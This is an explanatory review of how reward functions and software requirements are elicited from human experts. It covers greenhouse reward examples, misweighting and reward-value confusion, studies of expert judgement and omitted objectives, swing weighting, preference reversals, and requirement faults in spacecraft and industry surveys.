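# Eliciting reward functions and requirements from human experts

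## What it means to state a goal, and which mistakes better questions can correct

Elicitation is any structured way of getting a person to reveal what they want from a system, through statements, questions, comparisons or examples. The person is usually a domain expert, such as a physician, pilot or plant operator, who knows the task but may know nothing about machine learning. Software and systems engineers have long collected these wishes as requirements, written statements of what a system must or must not do. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the same wishes take the form of a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour. Training adjusts the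 system to increase the total.

People who know a task well still misstate what they want from it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three specifications that ought to match: the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system then does). Often two people share the work of specifying the goal. A domain expert states preferences and limits, and a practitioner trained in reinforcement learning turns them into a reward function, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes. Mistakes can therefore enter when the expert describes the goal or when the practitioner translates that description into a reward function.

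### One goal, written twice

In an invented example, a grower wants to keep a greenhouse near 20 °C at low cost. Every hour, a controller reads the temperature and sets the heater to off, low or high. On a cold night, the greenhouse loses 2 °C an hour with the heater off, holds its temperature on low and gains 2 °C an hour on high. The heater burns one unit of fuel an hour on low and two on high.

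The temperature is the state and the heater setting is the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for instance "high below 20 °C, low at 20 °C, off above it". A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, here three hours of temperatures and settings that start from 18 °C. The grower's reward function could be

r = −|T − 20| − F

where T is the temperature at the end of the hour and F is the fuel burned. Each degree of error costs one point and so does each unit of fuel.

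The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the second reward once, the third twice and so on: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.9, two possible nights come out like this:

| Hour | Steady night | Reward | Cold night | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, 20 °C | −2 | off, 16 °C | −4 |
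| 2 | low, 20 °C | −1 | off, 14 °C | −6 |
| 3 | low, 20 °C | −1 | off, 12 °C | −8 |
| Return | −2 − 0.9 − 0.81 | −3.71 | −4 − 5.4 − 6.48 | −15.88 |

The steady night ranks higher. A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories that start in the same state, so the grower has in effect written a ranking. The size of the rewards means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward would leave the ranking unchanged. The reward function also ranks uncertain outcomes, by their expected return. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks that driver above the parked car.

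As a requirement, the grower's goal might read: "The controller shall keep the greenhouse near 20 °C at low cost." The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, showed how much such a sentence leaves unsaid. He distinguished the requirement R, a wish about the world, from an environment assertion E, a claim about how the world behaves anyway, and from a specification S, which covers only what the machine can sense and control. The three should fit together so that R follows from E and S:

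E, S ⊢ R

In the greenhouse, R concerns the air around the plants. S might be "when the thermometer reads below 20 °C, set the heater to high". E must include the claim that the thermometer measures the temperature of that air. If the thermometer hangs beside the heater, it can stay above 20 °C while the plants freeze, and the controller will still satisfy S.

### How the statement goes wrong

Researchers care most about systematic errors, which people make repeatedly in the same direction, because these errors do not cancel out over many answers as random slips tend to.

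The simplest mistake is omission, leaving out something one cares about. The grower's formula has no term for humidity. If the controller can also work the vents, it uses the least fuel to hold 20 °C by keeping them shut, and mould spreads in the damp air. Misweighting means naming the right considerations but giving them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the grower subtracts ten points for each unit of fuel instead of one. The steady night now scores −37.1, while the cold night, with the heater off, still scores −15.88, and no other three-hour plan does better.

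Reward-value confusion is harder to see. The expert scores a state by how good it seems to be in, although the system will add up the scores over time. The grower thinks a cold house with the heater on high is in a promising condition, and so adds five points for every hour that the house starts below 20 °C and the heater runs on high. The steady night earns the bonus once and returns 1.29, but a seesaw night (high, off, high) earns it twice and returns 3.63, so the best behaviour under this formula is to let the house cool and then reheat it.

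People trained in reinforcement learning make this mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 of them, mostly graduate students, to write rewards that would keep a simulated creature fed. The creature must quench its thirst before it can eat. Most participants judged how good each condition was to be in. One gave +0.3 to "hungry but not thirsty", which made it optimal for the creature to stand at the water and drink forever.

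Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the confusion an exact form. Let r be the true reward, and let V* be the value function, which measures how much reward, relative to the long-run average, the best policy will go on to collect from each state. A stated reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from rescaling and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

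In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a common state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone −1 and a goal a large number M. The system can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and afterwards it returns to the common state, which takes a very long time to leave. If r̂ assigns the stepping stone even M/20, the system earns more stated reward per step by staying there forever than by rarely visiting the goal. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and the common state slow enough to leave. They deliberately made the example sensitive to conflation by making the goal hard to revisit and the stepping stone easy to stay on, and they concede that their definition is probably too strict for real tasks.

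The grower's bonus is a case of reward shaping, which means adding reward for steps that look helpful so that a system learns faster. Shaping can be harmless. If the bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states and the system moves from s to s′, the system gains reward on entering a promising state and loses it on leaving, whereas it keeps the grower's five points. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an unlimited horizon, a bonus of this form preserves the ranking of behaviours that share the same distribution of starting states.

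A goal stated in prose can be ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading. "Keep near 20 °C" could mean at every moment or on average over the night. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that linguists distinguish ambiguity from vagueness and several other related concepts. Strictly speaking, "near" is vague, because it has one meaning with no sharp boundary, but vagueness and ambiguity cause the same problem for an engineer. In its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, asks for statements that all intended audiences can interpret in only one way. It warns against "about", "close to" and "nearly", and calls for a range of values for every quantity. "Between 19 and 21 °C at all times" would comply.

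A statement can also contain too little or too much. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines both relative to a target behaviour. An objective is correct if the target is among the best behaviours under it, and underspecified if other behaviours do equally well. Suppose the grower gives one point for a house at 20 °C after the third hour, and nothing else. Six of the 27 possible heater plans end at 20 °C, so they tie, even though one overheats the house to 22 °C on the way. An objective is overspecified if it singles out the target but a smaller objective would too. A formula that also penalises the grower's controller for running the heater on high above 25 °C, a temperature the best plan never reaches, is overspecified but harmless. Requirements engineers worry about a more harmful kind, in which the statement prescribes the means. "Keep the house at 20 °C with the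 gas boiler" rules out a heat pump that might be cheaper. INCOSE's rule is to leave out the implementation unless there is a reason to constrain the design.

### When a question can repair the error

In all these errors, the statement implies something other than what the grower wants. An elicitation method can correct such an error if the grower already has the right preference and would reject the statement after seeing what it implies.

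Misweighting usually passes this test. A pairwise comparison asks the grower which is better, the steady night or the cold night. If k is the number of points deducted per unit of fuel, preferring the steady night means that −3.71k > −15.88, so k must be below about 4.28. The ten points that the grower wrote must therefore be wrong. Similarly, if someone would rather leave the car parked than crash on one trip in ten, and a safe trip earns 10 points, then a crash must lose more than 90 points.

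In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) turn this step into a procedure for any number of weights. They treat the weights as a point in space, and each answer rules out the part of the space on one side of a plane. With well-chosen pairs, the number of questions grows only in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms and κ rises with n and with the precision demanded. The guarantee assumes the first half of the test, that the respondent answers from one fixed set of true weights.

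Finding an omitted objective takes a different kind of question. If nights are described only by temperature and fuel, comparing them will never bring up humidity, however many comparisons the grower answers. Shi and Knox therefore add a listing stage before the weighing, which involves writing down every objective, asking why each one matters, and repeating until the answers yield no deeper objectives. If the grower is asked why 20 °C matters, the answer ("so that the plants stay healthy") has a fair chance of leading to damp and mould. A picture of the mouldy crop would work better, but someone has to think of drawing it.

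Questions do not correct false beliefs in the same way. A grower who wrongly believes that seedlings thrive at 12 °C will approve of the cold night. Jackson listed faulty reasoning about the environment as a source of failure, separate from requirements that people identify wrongly or express obscurely. Correcting it takes evidence about the world. Preferences can also depend on beliefs. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it but believe that vegetables are good for her. Her choice is the same either way, and an assistant that cannot tell the two apart may plan the wrong meals for her.

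The grower may also not have a preference yet, having never considered how many seedlings they would give up to cut the fuel bill by a tenth. The question then prompts the grower to form one, and different wording might have prompted a different one. Neither answer corrects anything, because the grower had no earlier preference to misreport. Asking may still be useful, but its success shouldn't be measured by accuracy.

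A grower may also know exactly what they want but have no way to express it in the language used to state the goal. Suppose that seedlings survive two cold hours in a night and die in the third. A reward function that depends only on the current temperature and heater setting must penalise the third cold hour the same as the first, apart from discounting. Someone has to add a count of cold hours to the state, because no question about the weights can fix this. Goals in classical planning list the facts that must hold at the end, and Rani and colleagues show that no such goal can require a detour when a shorter plan ends in the same place. They also show that there is always a reward function under which the detour is optimal. Their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, so it shows that a reward function can permit the detour but leaves open whether one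 can require it.

### Formulas have computable consequences, sentences have readers

The test depends on the expert seeing what follows from a statement. For a reward function, anyone can calculate this. Given the formula, the discount factor and a model of how the environment responds, they can work out the return of any trajectory and, in a small environment, the best policy. Two people who run the calculation get the same answer, even if they disagree about what the author meant. Rani and colleagues checked their lay participants' reward functions this way. They used value iteration, a standard algorithm, to compute the behaviour that each set of scores implied, then compared it with the behaviour they had asked for.

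In a large environment, designers usually train a policy and watch it instead of doing the calculation. Muslimani and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing and encourages designers to tune the reward to one algorithm. The result also depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. If the thermometer is in the right place in the simulated greenhouse but not in the real one, the grower will approve a simulated night that the real greenhouse will not reproduce.

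A sentence in prose has no effect until someone reads it, and people can read the same sentence differently. Jackson observed that words like "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) makes the same point about "real-time", which stakeholders interpret very differently depending on their background.

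Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, measured this disagreement. They took 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and had a language model translate each one into formal logic several times. They then used a solver, a program that decides whether any situation can satisfy a set of formulas, to look for a situation that one translation allowed and another ruled out. It found one for 12 of the 64 requirements. In their example of a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, one translation included both endpoints, another excluded both, and a third excluded 33 but included 40.

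Once the sentences are in logic, their consequences can be computed just as those of a reward function can. The solver showed, for example, that the requirement about venous pressure falling below its lower limit could never apply, because another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. An engineer would have to judge whether this is a defect, and may well want the requirement as a safeguard in case the other one fails. Hall and Eiers therefore treat the finding as a prompt for review.

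However, translating a requirement into logic still involves interpreting it, only at an earlier stage. After the language model had rewritten the 12 doubtful requirements, all its translations agreed, but that shows only that the model now interprets each sentence in one way. The author may have meant something else, so the system hands the final wording back to a person. *ClarifySTL* (2026), which translates requirements into a logic for signals that change over time, involves the author sooner. It compares several translations of one sentence and turns the differences into questions for the user. A question for the grower could be whether 18 °C at three in the morning is acceptable if the night averages 20 °C. Most growers could answer that at once, and the answer would settle what "keep" was supposed to mean.

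## Experts' judgements compared with their stated criteria, 1960s to 1990s

Someone who cannot write down what they want may still recognise it on sight. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, retells a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. When a colleague asked why a shadow on an X-ray was a metastasis, he answered, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors, each with an elaborate reason, but Slovic warned that such a list may not match what they really do. By the 1960s psychologists could check this by collecting an expert's judgements of many cases, finding a formula that reproduced them, and comparing the formula with the expert's own account.

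### Fitting a formula to an expert

The method goes by the names of policy capturing and judgement analysis. Cues x₁ to xₙ describe each case, and the expert gives the case a rating Y. Regression then finds the weights b that leave the smallest total squared error e in

Y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ + e

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) split the variation in an expert's ratings into a systematic part, which follows the cues, and an unsystematic remainder. The systematic share, R², measures how consistently the expert uses the cues.

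Slovic used analysis of variance, a close relative of regression, to study two young stockbrokers with about three years' experience each. Broker A picked the 11 facts about a company that he would need before recommending its stock. Slovic reduced each fact to two levels, such as "up" or "down", and invented 128 companies that covered a balanced selection of the 2,048 possible combinations. The brokers took home a notebook describing the companies and spent nine or ten hours rating them from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy).

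Because the design was balanced, the other facts average out and each fact's weight is the difference between two average ratings. Broker A gave companies with good near-term prospects an average of 6.70 and those with poor prospects 4.53, so the effect of prospects was 2.17 points. The yearly trend in earnings changed Broker A's average by only 0.11 but changed Broker B's by 2.11, more than any other fact did. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who chose stocks in much the same way, yet their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

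After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the 11 facts according to how much they thought each had mattered. Broker A's points came very close to the effects Slovic had calculated, and Broker B's were less accurate. But Slovic had also calculated how much of the variance in the ratings each fact explained, which depends on the square of its effect, and both brokers were far off by that measure. For Broker A, prospects mattered five times as much as the past year's performance by effect (2.17 against 0.43), and about 26 times as much by variance explained (33.4% against 1.3%). Slovic preferred the measure based on effects, partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. That may be right, but a measure chosen because it agrees with the experts can't be evidence that they are accurate.

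Both sets of weights also missed how the factors interacted. Broker A preferred high dividend yields when profit margins were falling and low yields when they were rising. These preferences nearly cancelled out in his average ratings (5.56 for low yields, 5.67 for high ones), so a list of weights would make yield look irrelevant. When Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern, he explained that a company with good growth ahead usually keeps its profits, so a large dividend alongside rising margins suggests a less promising outlook. Interactions like this made up 27% of the total effects on Broker A's ratings and 19% of those on Broker B's. A reward function that adds up separate terms for yield and margin could not represent them.

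Two brokers are a very small sample. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman proposed the method to investment researchers in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972). They included an experiment of their own, but they too asked readers to treat the experiment as "a methodological illustration" because of limits in the participants and the cases.

Other researchers fitted such formulas to a wide range of people. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists loan officers, admissions committees, literary critics, trout hatchery employees and US senators, whose votes the formulas could predict. Linear equations accounted for most of the predictable variation. The review also reports that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that when each cue points steadily in one direction and the data contain some error, a linear formula fits well even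 if its weights are far from the best ones. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that experts add up weighted cues in their heads.

Such a formula can still be useful. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarised research in which formulas with statistically optimal weights beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes such as graduate students' grades. Those predictions could be checked against the actual grades, but no later outcome can show what a grower ought to want from a greenhouse. A formula fitted to the grower's judgements can therefore only be checked against the grower's own views.

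### Whether people know their own weights

In 1976 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from six experiments that people are unaware of what affects their judgements. They wrote that investigators who relied on introspection "would be better advised to remain in the armchair". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein thought this claim might be overstated, since researchers studying choice had often confirmed people's reports with other data.

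Asking respondents to divide 100 points among criteria also tests both whether they know their own policy and whether they can put it into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, separated the two by asking students to pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. Many succeeded, far more than guessing would explain. This suggests that people know more about their own judgements than their stated weights show.

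*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from among their colleagues' policies. The doctors recognised the policies they had stated themselves no better than those the researchers had fitted to their decisions. If people can fail to recognise a policy they stated themselves, their failure to recognise fitted weights is weak evidence that the weights are wrong.

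In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) treats these tests as comparisons between two models of the same person, one inferred from their judgements and one based on their answers to questions. Either model may be inaccurate. The statistical model may rest on too few cases or assume the wrong kind of formula, and the question about weights may be confusing. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* addresses part of this problem. Participants report both their weights and whether they used any of three common shortcuts, and the researchers check both reports against models fitted to the participants' choices.

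For elicitation, experts' ability to correct a draft may matter more than their ability to state their weights unaided. Broker A could not express the link between yield and margins by dividing 100 points, but he could explain it when he saw the graph. Doherty and colleagues report that people learn complex tasks much better when shown the weights and relationships in their own judgements than when shown outcomes.

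### Soybean rules from an expert and from examples

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases, had the same difficulty. An engineer would interview the specialist and write rules of the form "if these conditions hold, make this decision". Often the engineer did not understand the specialist's jargon and the specialist did not understand what the engineer needed.

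In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, computer scientists at the University of Illinois, compared interviewing an expert with learning from examples. The task was to identify which of 15 diseases a soybean plant had, using 35 descriptors that covered the weather, the time of year and the state of the leaves, stems and seeds. A plant pathologist stated one set of rules. A program called AQ11 produced the other from 290 diagnosed cases, by searching for conditions that cases of one disease met and cases of the others did not. On 340 further cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the pathologist's rules.

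This is a large difference, but the comparison was uneven. AQ11's rules could be checked against the answers to 290 cases, while the pathologist worked from experience. A fairer comparison would have let the pathologist test the stated rules on the same 290 cases and revise them. The choice of cases may also have helped the program. Michalski and Chilausky had selected the 290 to be varied, so most of the remaining cases probably resembled at least one of them. The experiment also involved only one crop and one expert.

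AQ11 still needed someone who knew soybeans to choose the 35 descriptors and supply the diagnoses, and its rules would have reproduced any consistent mistake in those diagnoses. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a message between researchers, describes discrepancies between the 1980 paper and two versions of the data then in circulation, so later accuracies measured on "the soybean data" are not always comparable.

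Whether an expert's judgements make good training examples depends on how the expert learned to make them. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. They add that feeling confident in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. Plant pathologists, who can check a diagnosis by sending a sample to a laboratory, meet these conditions better than stockbrokers do.

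### How many objectives people leave out

Methods that fit weights or learn rules start from a given list of considerations. Broker A named 11 facts, and Slovic's method could not have detected that one was missing. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, set out to measure how much such lists omit.

Participants were asked to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down in some form. Ticked objectives that they had not written down counted as omissions.

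| Participants | Decision | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 MBA students | Choice of MBA programme, already made | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Choice of MBA programme, already made | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 MBA students | Choice of summer internship, under way | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students choosing internships had a whole week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and still omitted more than half of their objectives. Many of the omitted objectives were important. Among the executive students, 35% failed to write down the objective they ranked first a week later. The internship students rated the objectives they had omitted at 6.8 out of 9 for importance on average, against 7.4 for the ones they listed.

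Bond and colleagues argue that participants didn't tick objectives just because the checklist was long, since they were anonymous and nobody would rate an objective highly if they had ticked it only for show. They also included a made-up objective, about mentoring other employees, in the importance ratings, and it scored only 2.9. Participants were generous when they matched their own lists to the master list (one counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for "helps me make good networking contacts"), which would make the number of omissions too low. The master list may still have given some students a new objective rather than reminding them of one they already had.

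Keeney found similar omissions among executives. In 1995 he began helping Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquisitions, to define its objectives. He interviewed 12 leaders for about an hour each, prompted them about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each leader their own list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average leader had named 14, or 36%. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list expressed what the company wanted. This was a looser test than the students faced, because each student had ticked every objective individually. Bond and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that omissions lead to worse decisions.

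### Which prompts recover them

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tried to help people list their objectives more completely. Giving examples made the lists worse. MBA students who were first shown four sample objectives later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who were shown none. The examples seem to have kept the students focused on one part of the problem, as three of the four concerned the reputation or ranking of the school and its faculty. A more varied set might have done less harm.

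Students who used category headings such as "personal costs" listed more objectives than students with a blank page (12.7 against 9.2), but they too missed 7.9 objectives. The headings led them to describe their objectives in finer detail without covering a wider range.

Asking a second time worked better, as long as people believed they had left objectives out. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives each for choosing an internship, then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

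| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 |
| Warning, then "at least three more" | 3.08 |
| Warning, then "at least six more" | 3.90 |
| Warning, then "at least nine more" | 4.87 |
| Warning, then "add any" under four category headings | 3.56 |

Only a fifth of the students who were simply asked to review their list added anything. Across all the prompts, students rated their additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28). However, these figures don't measure coverage, and the experiment with headings had shown that a longer list can have the same gaps. A smaller study measured coverage directly, using twenty doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic. On their second attempt, with category headings, they added on average 2.9 objectives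 from the master list that they had missed on their first. This was an improvement of about 30%, but they still left out roughly 9 of the 22 objectives they considered relevant.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people make a list alone and try to double it before they look at a template or talk to colleagues, because other people's ideas can narrow their thinking just as the examples did.

### A weight needs a range

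Once the list is complete, the items on it still need weights. Decision analysts often score an option with an additive formula:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of objective i among the available options to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight therefore measures the value of going from the worst level to the best on its objective, so it has to change if either level changes.

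Suppose the grower from the greenhouse example is choosing a new heating system. The systems on offer lose between 2% and 10% of the seedlings and cost between €2,000 and €6,000 a year. To find the weights by swing weighting, an analyst asks the grower to imagine a system that loses 10% of the seedlings and costs €6,000 a year, and to say whether they would rather improve the losses or the cost to its best level. The grower chooses the losses, so the analyst gives that swing 100 points. The grower thinks the swing in cost would be worth half as much, so it gets 50. Dividing by the total of 150 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If value rises in a straight line as losses and cost fall, reducing losses by 8 percentage points is worth twice as much as saving €4,000 a year, so each percentage point is worth €1,000 a year.

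Now suppose that the supplier withdraws some models, and the rest all cost between €4,000 and €5,000. The grower's tastes are the same, but the swing in cost has shrunk to a quarter of its size and deserves only 12.5 points. The weights become 0.89 and 0.11. Two of the remaining systems show what happens if the grower keeps the old weights:

| System | Seedlings lost | Yearly cost | Score with the old weights | Score with the new weights |
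|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | €5,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 6% | €4,000 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

System A costs €1,000 more but saves an extra two percentage points of seedlings, worth €2,000 to this grower, so it is the better buy. However, System B scores higher under the old weights. "Seedlings matter twice as much as cost" was true of the original catalogue, but in the shorter one they matter eight times as much. Slovic's brokers had a similar problem when they divided their 100 points, because no figure was given for a "high" dividend yield and each broker had to imagine one.

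A reward function with a coefficient per unit, such as one point per unit of fuel, does not depend on the range in this way. But an expert who calls fuel "fairly important" has not given a coefficient, and a practitioner who turns the phrase into one has to guess which range the expert had in mind.

In the 1990s decision researchers tested whether people adjust the weight they give an attribute when the range of its values changes. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights much too little. In 1995 Gregory Fischer compared ways of asking for the weights. Direct ratings of importance responded least to the range, swing weights responded more, and explicit trade-offs, where people say how much of one thing they would give up for another, responded most. Both sets of experiments used students, so they do not show how well specialists would do with familiar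 quantities. They do suggest that questions should state the amounts involved, and that the most natural question, "How important is fuel?", is among the worst.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

Swing weighting assumes that the grower has a rate of exchange between money and seedlings, which a careful question can bring out. Experiments on gambling by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic put this assumption in doubt. A typical pair of bets looks like this:

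- The safe bet wins $4 with a chance of 35 in 36 and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot wins $16 with a chance of 11 in 36 and otherwise loses $1.50.

When offered a safe bet and a long shot worth almost the same on average ($3.86 and $3.85), many people choose the safe bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often demand more for the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. Choices and prices are both supposed to reveal which bet a person prefers, but here they ranked the bets in opposite orders.

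Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money, and found the same pattern. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion caused it, but the reversals persisted in experiments they ran in 1979 that were designed to rule out such explanations.

One reading is that people have a preference and pricing distorts it. Because a price is an amount of money, people start from the $16 prize and adjust too little for the poor odds. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein mention this kind of anchoring as a proposed explanation. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman supported part of it by also asking people to choose between the bets and fixed sums of money. They traced most reversals to people pricing the long shot too high relative to their own choices, and only a small share to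 choices that contradicted one another. If this reading is right, an analyst should trust the choices and correct the prices.

But choices can be unreliable too. In an experiment by Slovic that the 1977 review describes, people had to choose between options they had earlier valued equally. Instead of picking at random, they consistently chose the option that was better on the more important dimension, a choice that is easy to justify. The experiment doesn't show whether these choices were biased or the earlier valuations were inaccurate, in which case the options had never been equal.

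Results like these led Tversky to the view that people partly construct their preferences while answering. His main evidence was that elicitation methods that ought to be equivalent produce systematically different answers. On this view, the grower's exchange rate may depend on whether the analyst asks about swings or prices.

Several economists replied that the reversals come from inexperience. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with people who had reversed their preferences, selling them the long shot at their high price, swapping it for the safe bet, and buying that back cheaply. After losing money a few times, most people stopped reversing. James Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals also became much rarer over repeated rounds of a market. Plott concluded that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback. One objection is that practice in a market teaches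 people how to bid, and they can learn to avoid losses without learning anything about what they want.

Domain experts have no market in which to practise answering most of the questions put to them. A physician who weighs pain against months of life will not get to test the answer in a dozen trades. Other methods could have their own biases, including comparisons between trajectories and the standard gamble, in which patients state what risk of death they would accept for a cure. An analyst can at least ask a question in two ways and show the expert any contradiction. A broker who set a price in haste will usually withdraw one of the answers at once, but someone who has to stop and think about which answer to keep is probably deciding the matter for the first time.

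## Errors in written requirements, in prose and in logic, from the 1990s

An expert's answers usually pass through other people before they reach a machine. In a typical software project, an analyst interviews the future users and other stakeholders, reads their documents, watches them work, perhaps shows them a mock-up, and writes down what the system must do. Developers build from that document, and testers, who may work for another company, use it to decide whether the result is right. Any of these people can misunderstand the others.

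Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, distinguish errors, faults and failures, which people often call "errors" without distinction. An error is a mistake in someone's thinking, a fault is the resulting defect in a document or program, and a failure occurs when the running system doesn't do what its users required. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that damp air encourages mould (error) writes a greenhouse specification with no limit on humidity (fault), and the crop rots (failure). One error can cause several faults, and some faults never cause a failure. Some researchers count faults in documents and others start from failures, so they can reach different conclusions.

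### Tracing spacecraft faults back to requirements

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined the software errors that engineers found during late testing of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each one, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what in the project made that mistake likely.

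In about half of the safety-related cases (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. In others, the developers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data were plausible, or had set a limit to the wrong value. Wrong limits were especially likely to be safety-related (73% were). Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Lutz traced most of the other faults to people failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related ones.

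Testing had caught all of these faults, so they reveal little about what testers miss. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, later added spacecraft in flight. They read 326 reports from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft that had already launched. Staff file such a report whenever the system surprises them, even if it turns out to be working correctly. In 65 of the test reports and 25 of the flight reports, the surprise taught the staff something about the requirements:

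| What came to light | Testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete requirement, fixed in the software | 35 | 11 |
| Unexpected interaction between requirements, fixed by a new operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, fixed in the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement, nothing changed | 22 | 4 |

In the last two rows, the software met its requirements, but people had expected something else. One tester assumed that a component would reject commands sent while it was switched off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required. On another spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover. Lutz and Mikulski warn that if the documents aren't changed after a tester's misunderstanding, the operators may repeat it in flight.

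Better interviews would not have prevented everything in the first row. Four of the 11 flight cases were new requirements to compensate for failed or worn-out hardware, such as a damaged solar array that could not open properly. In another case, debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, and the engineers then wrote a requirement for coping with similar events. They may not have wanted this before the accident, so they would have had no reason to mention it in an interview.

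Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* raises the same doubt about a longer record. Of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace, NASA's reviewers judged that additional code could have averted 40%, while only 16% came from ordinary programming mistakes. Prokop questions whether missing code should be attributed to missing requirements, citing the F-22 fighters whose software failed when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement about the date line or whether a realistic test flight was the better way to find the problem. The reviewers also had the benefit of hindsight, which makes almost any accident look preventable with a few more lines of code.

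### What project teams complain about

Spacecraft engineers keep unusually good records. For ordinary companies, the largest source is the NaPiRE family of surveys. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) reports answers from one person at each of 228 organisations in ten countries. Each respondent picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and marked those that had caused a project to fail.

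| Problem | Organisations that picked it | Of these, blamed it for a failed project |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Goals or requirements that keep changing | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract, open to several readings | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Stakeholders who confuse requirements with familiar solutions | 56 (25%) | 10 |
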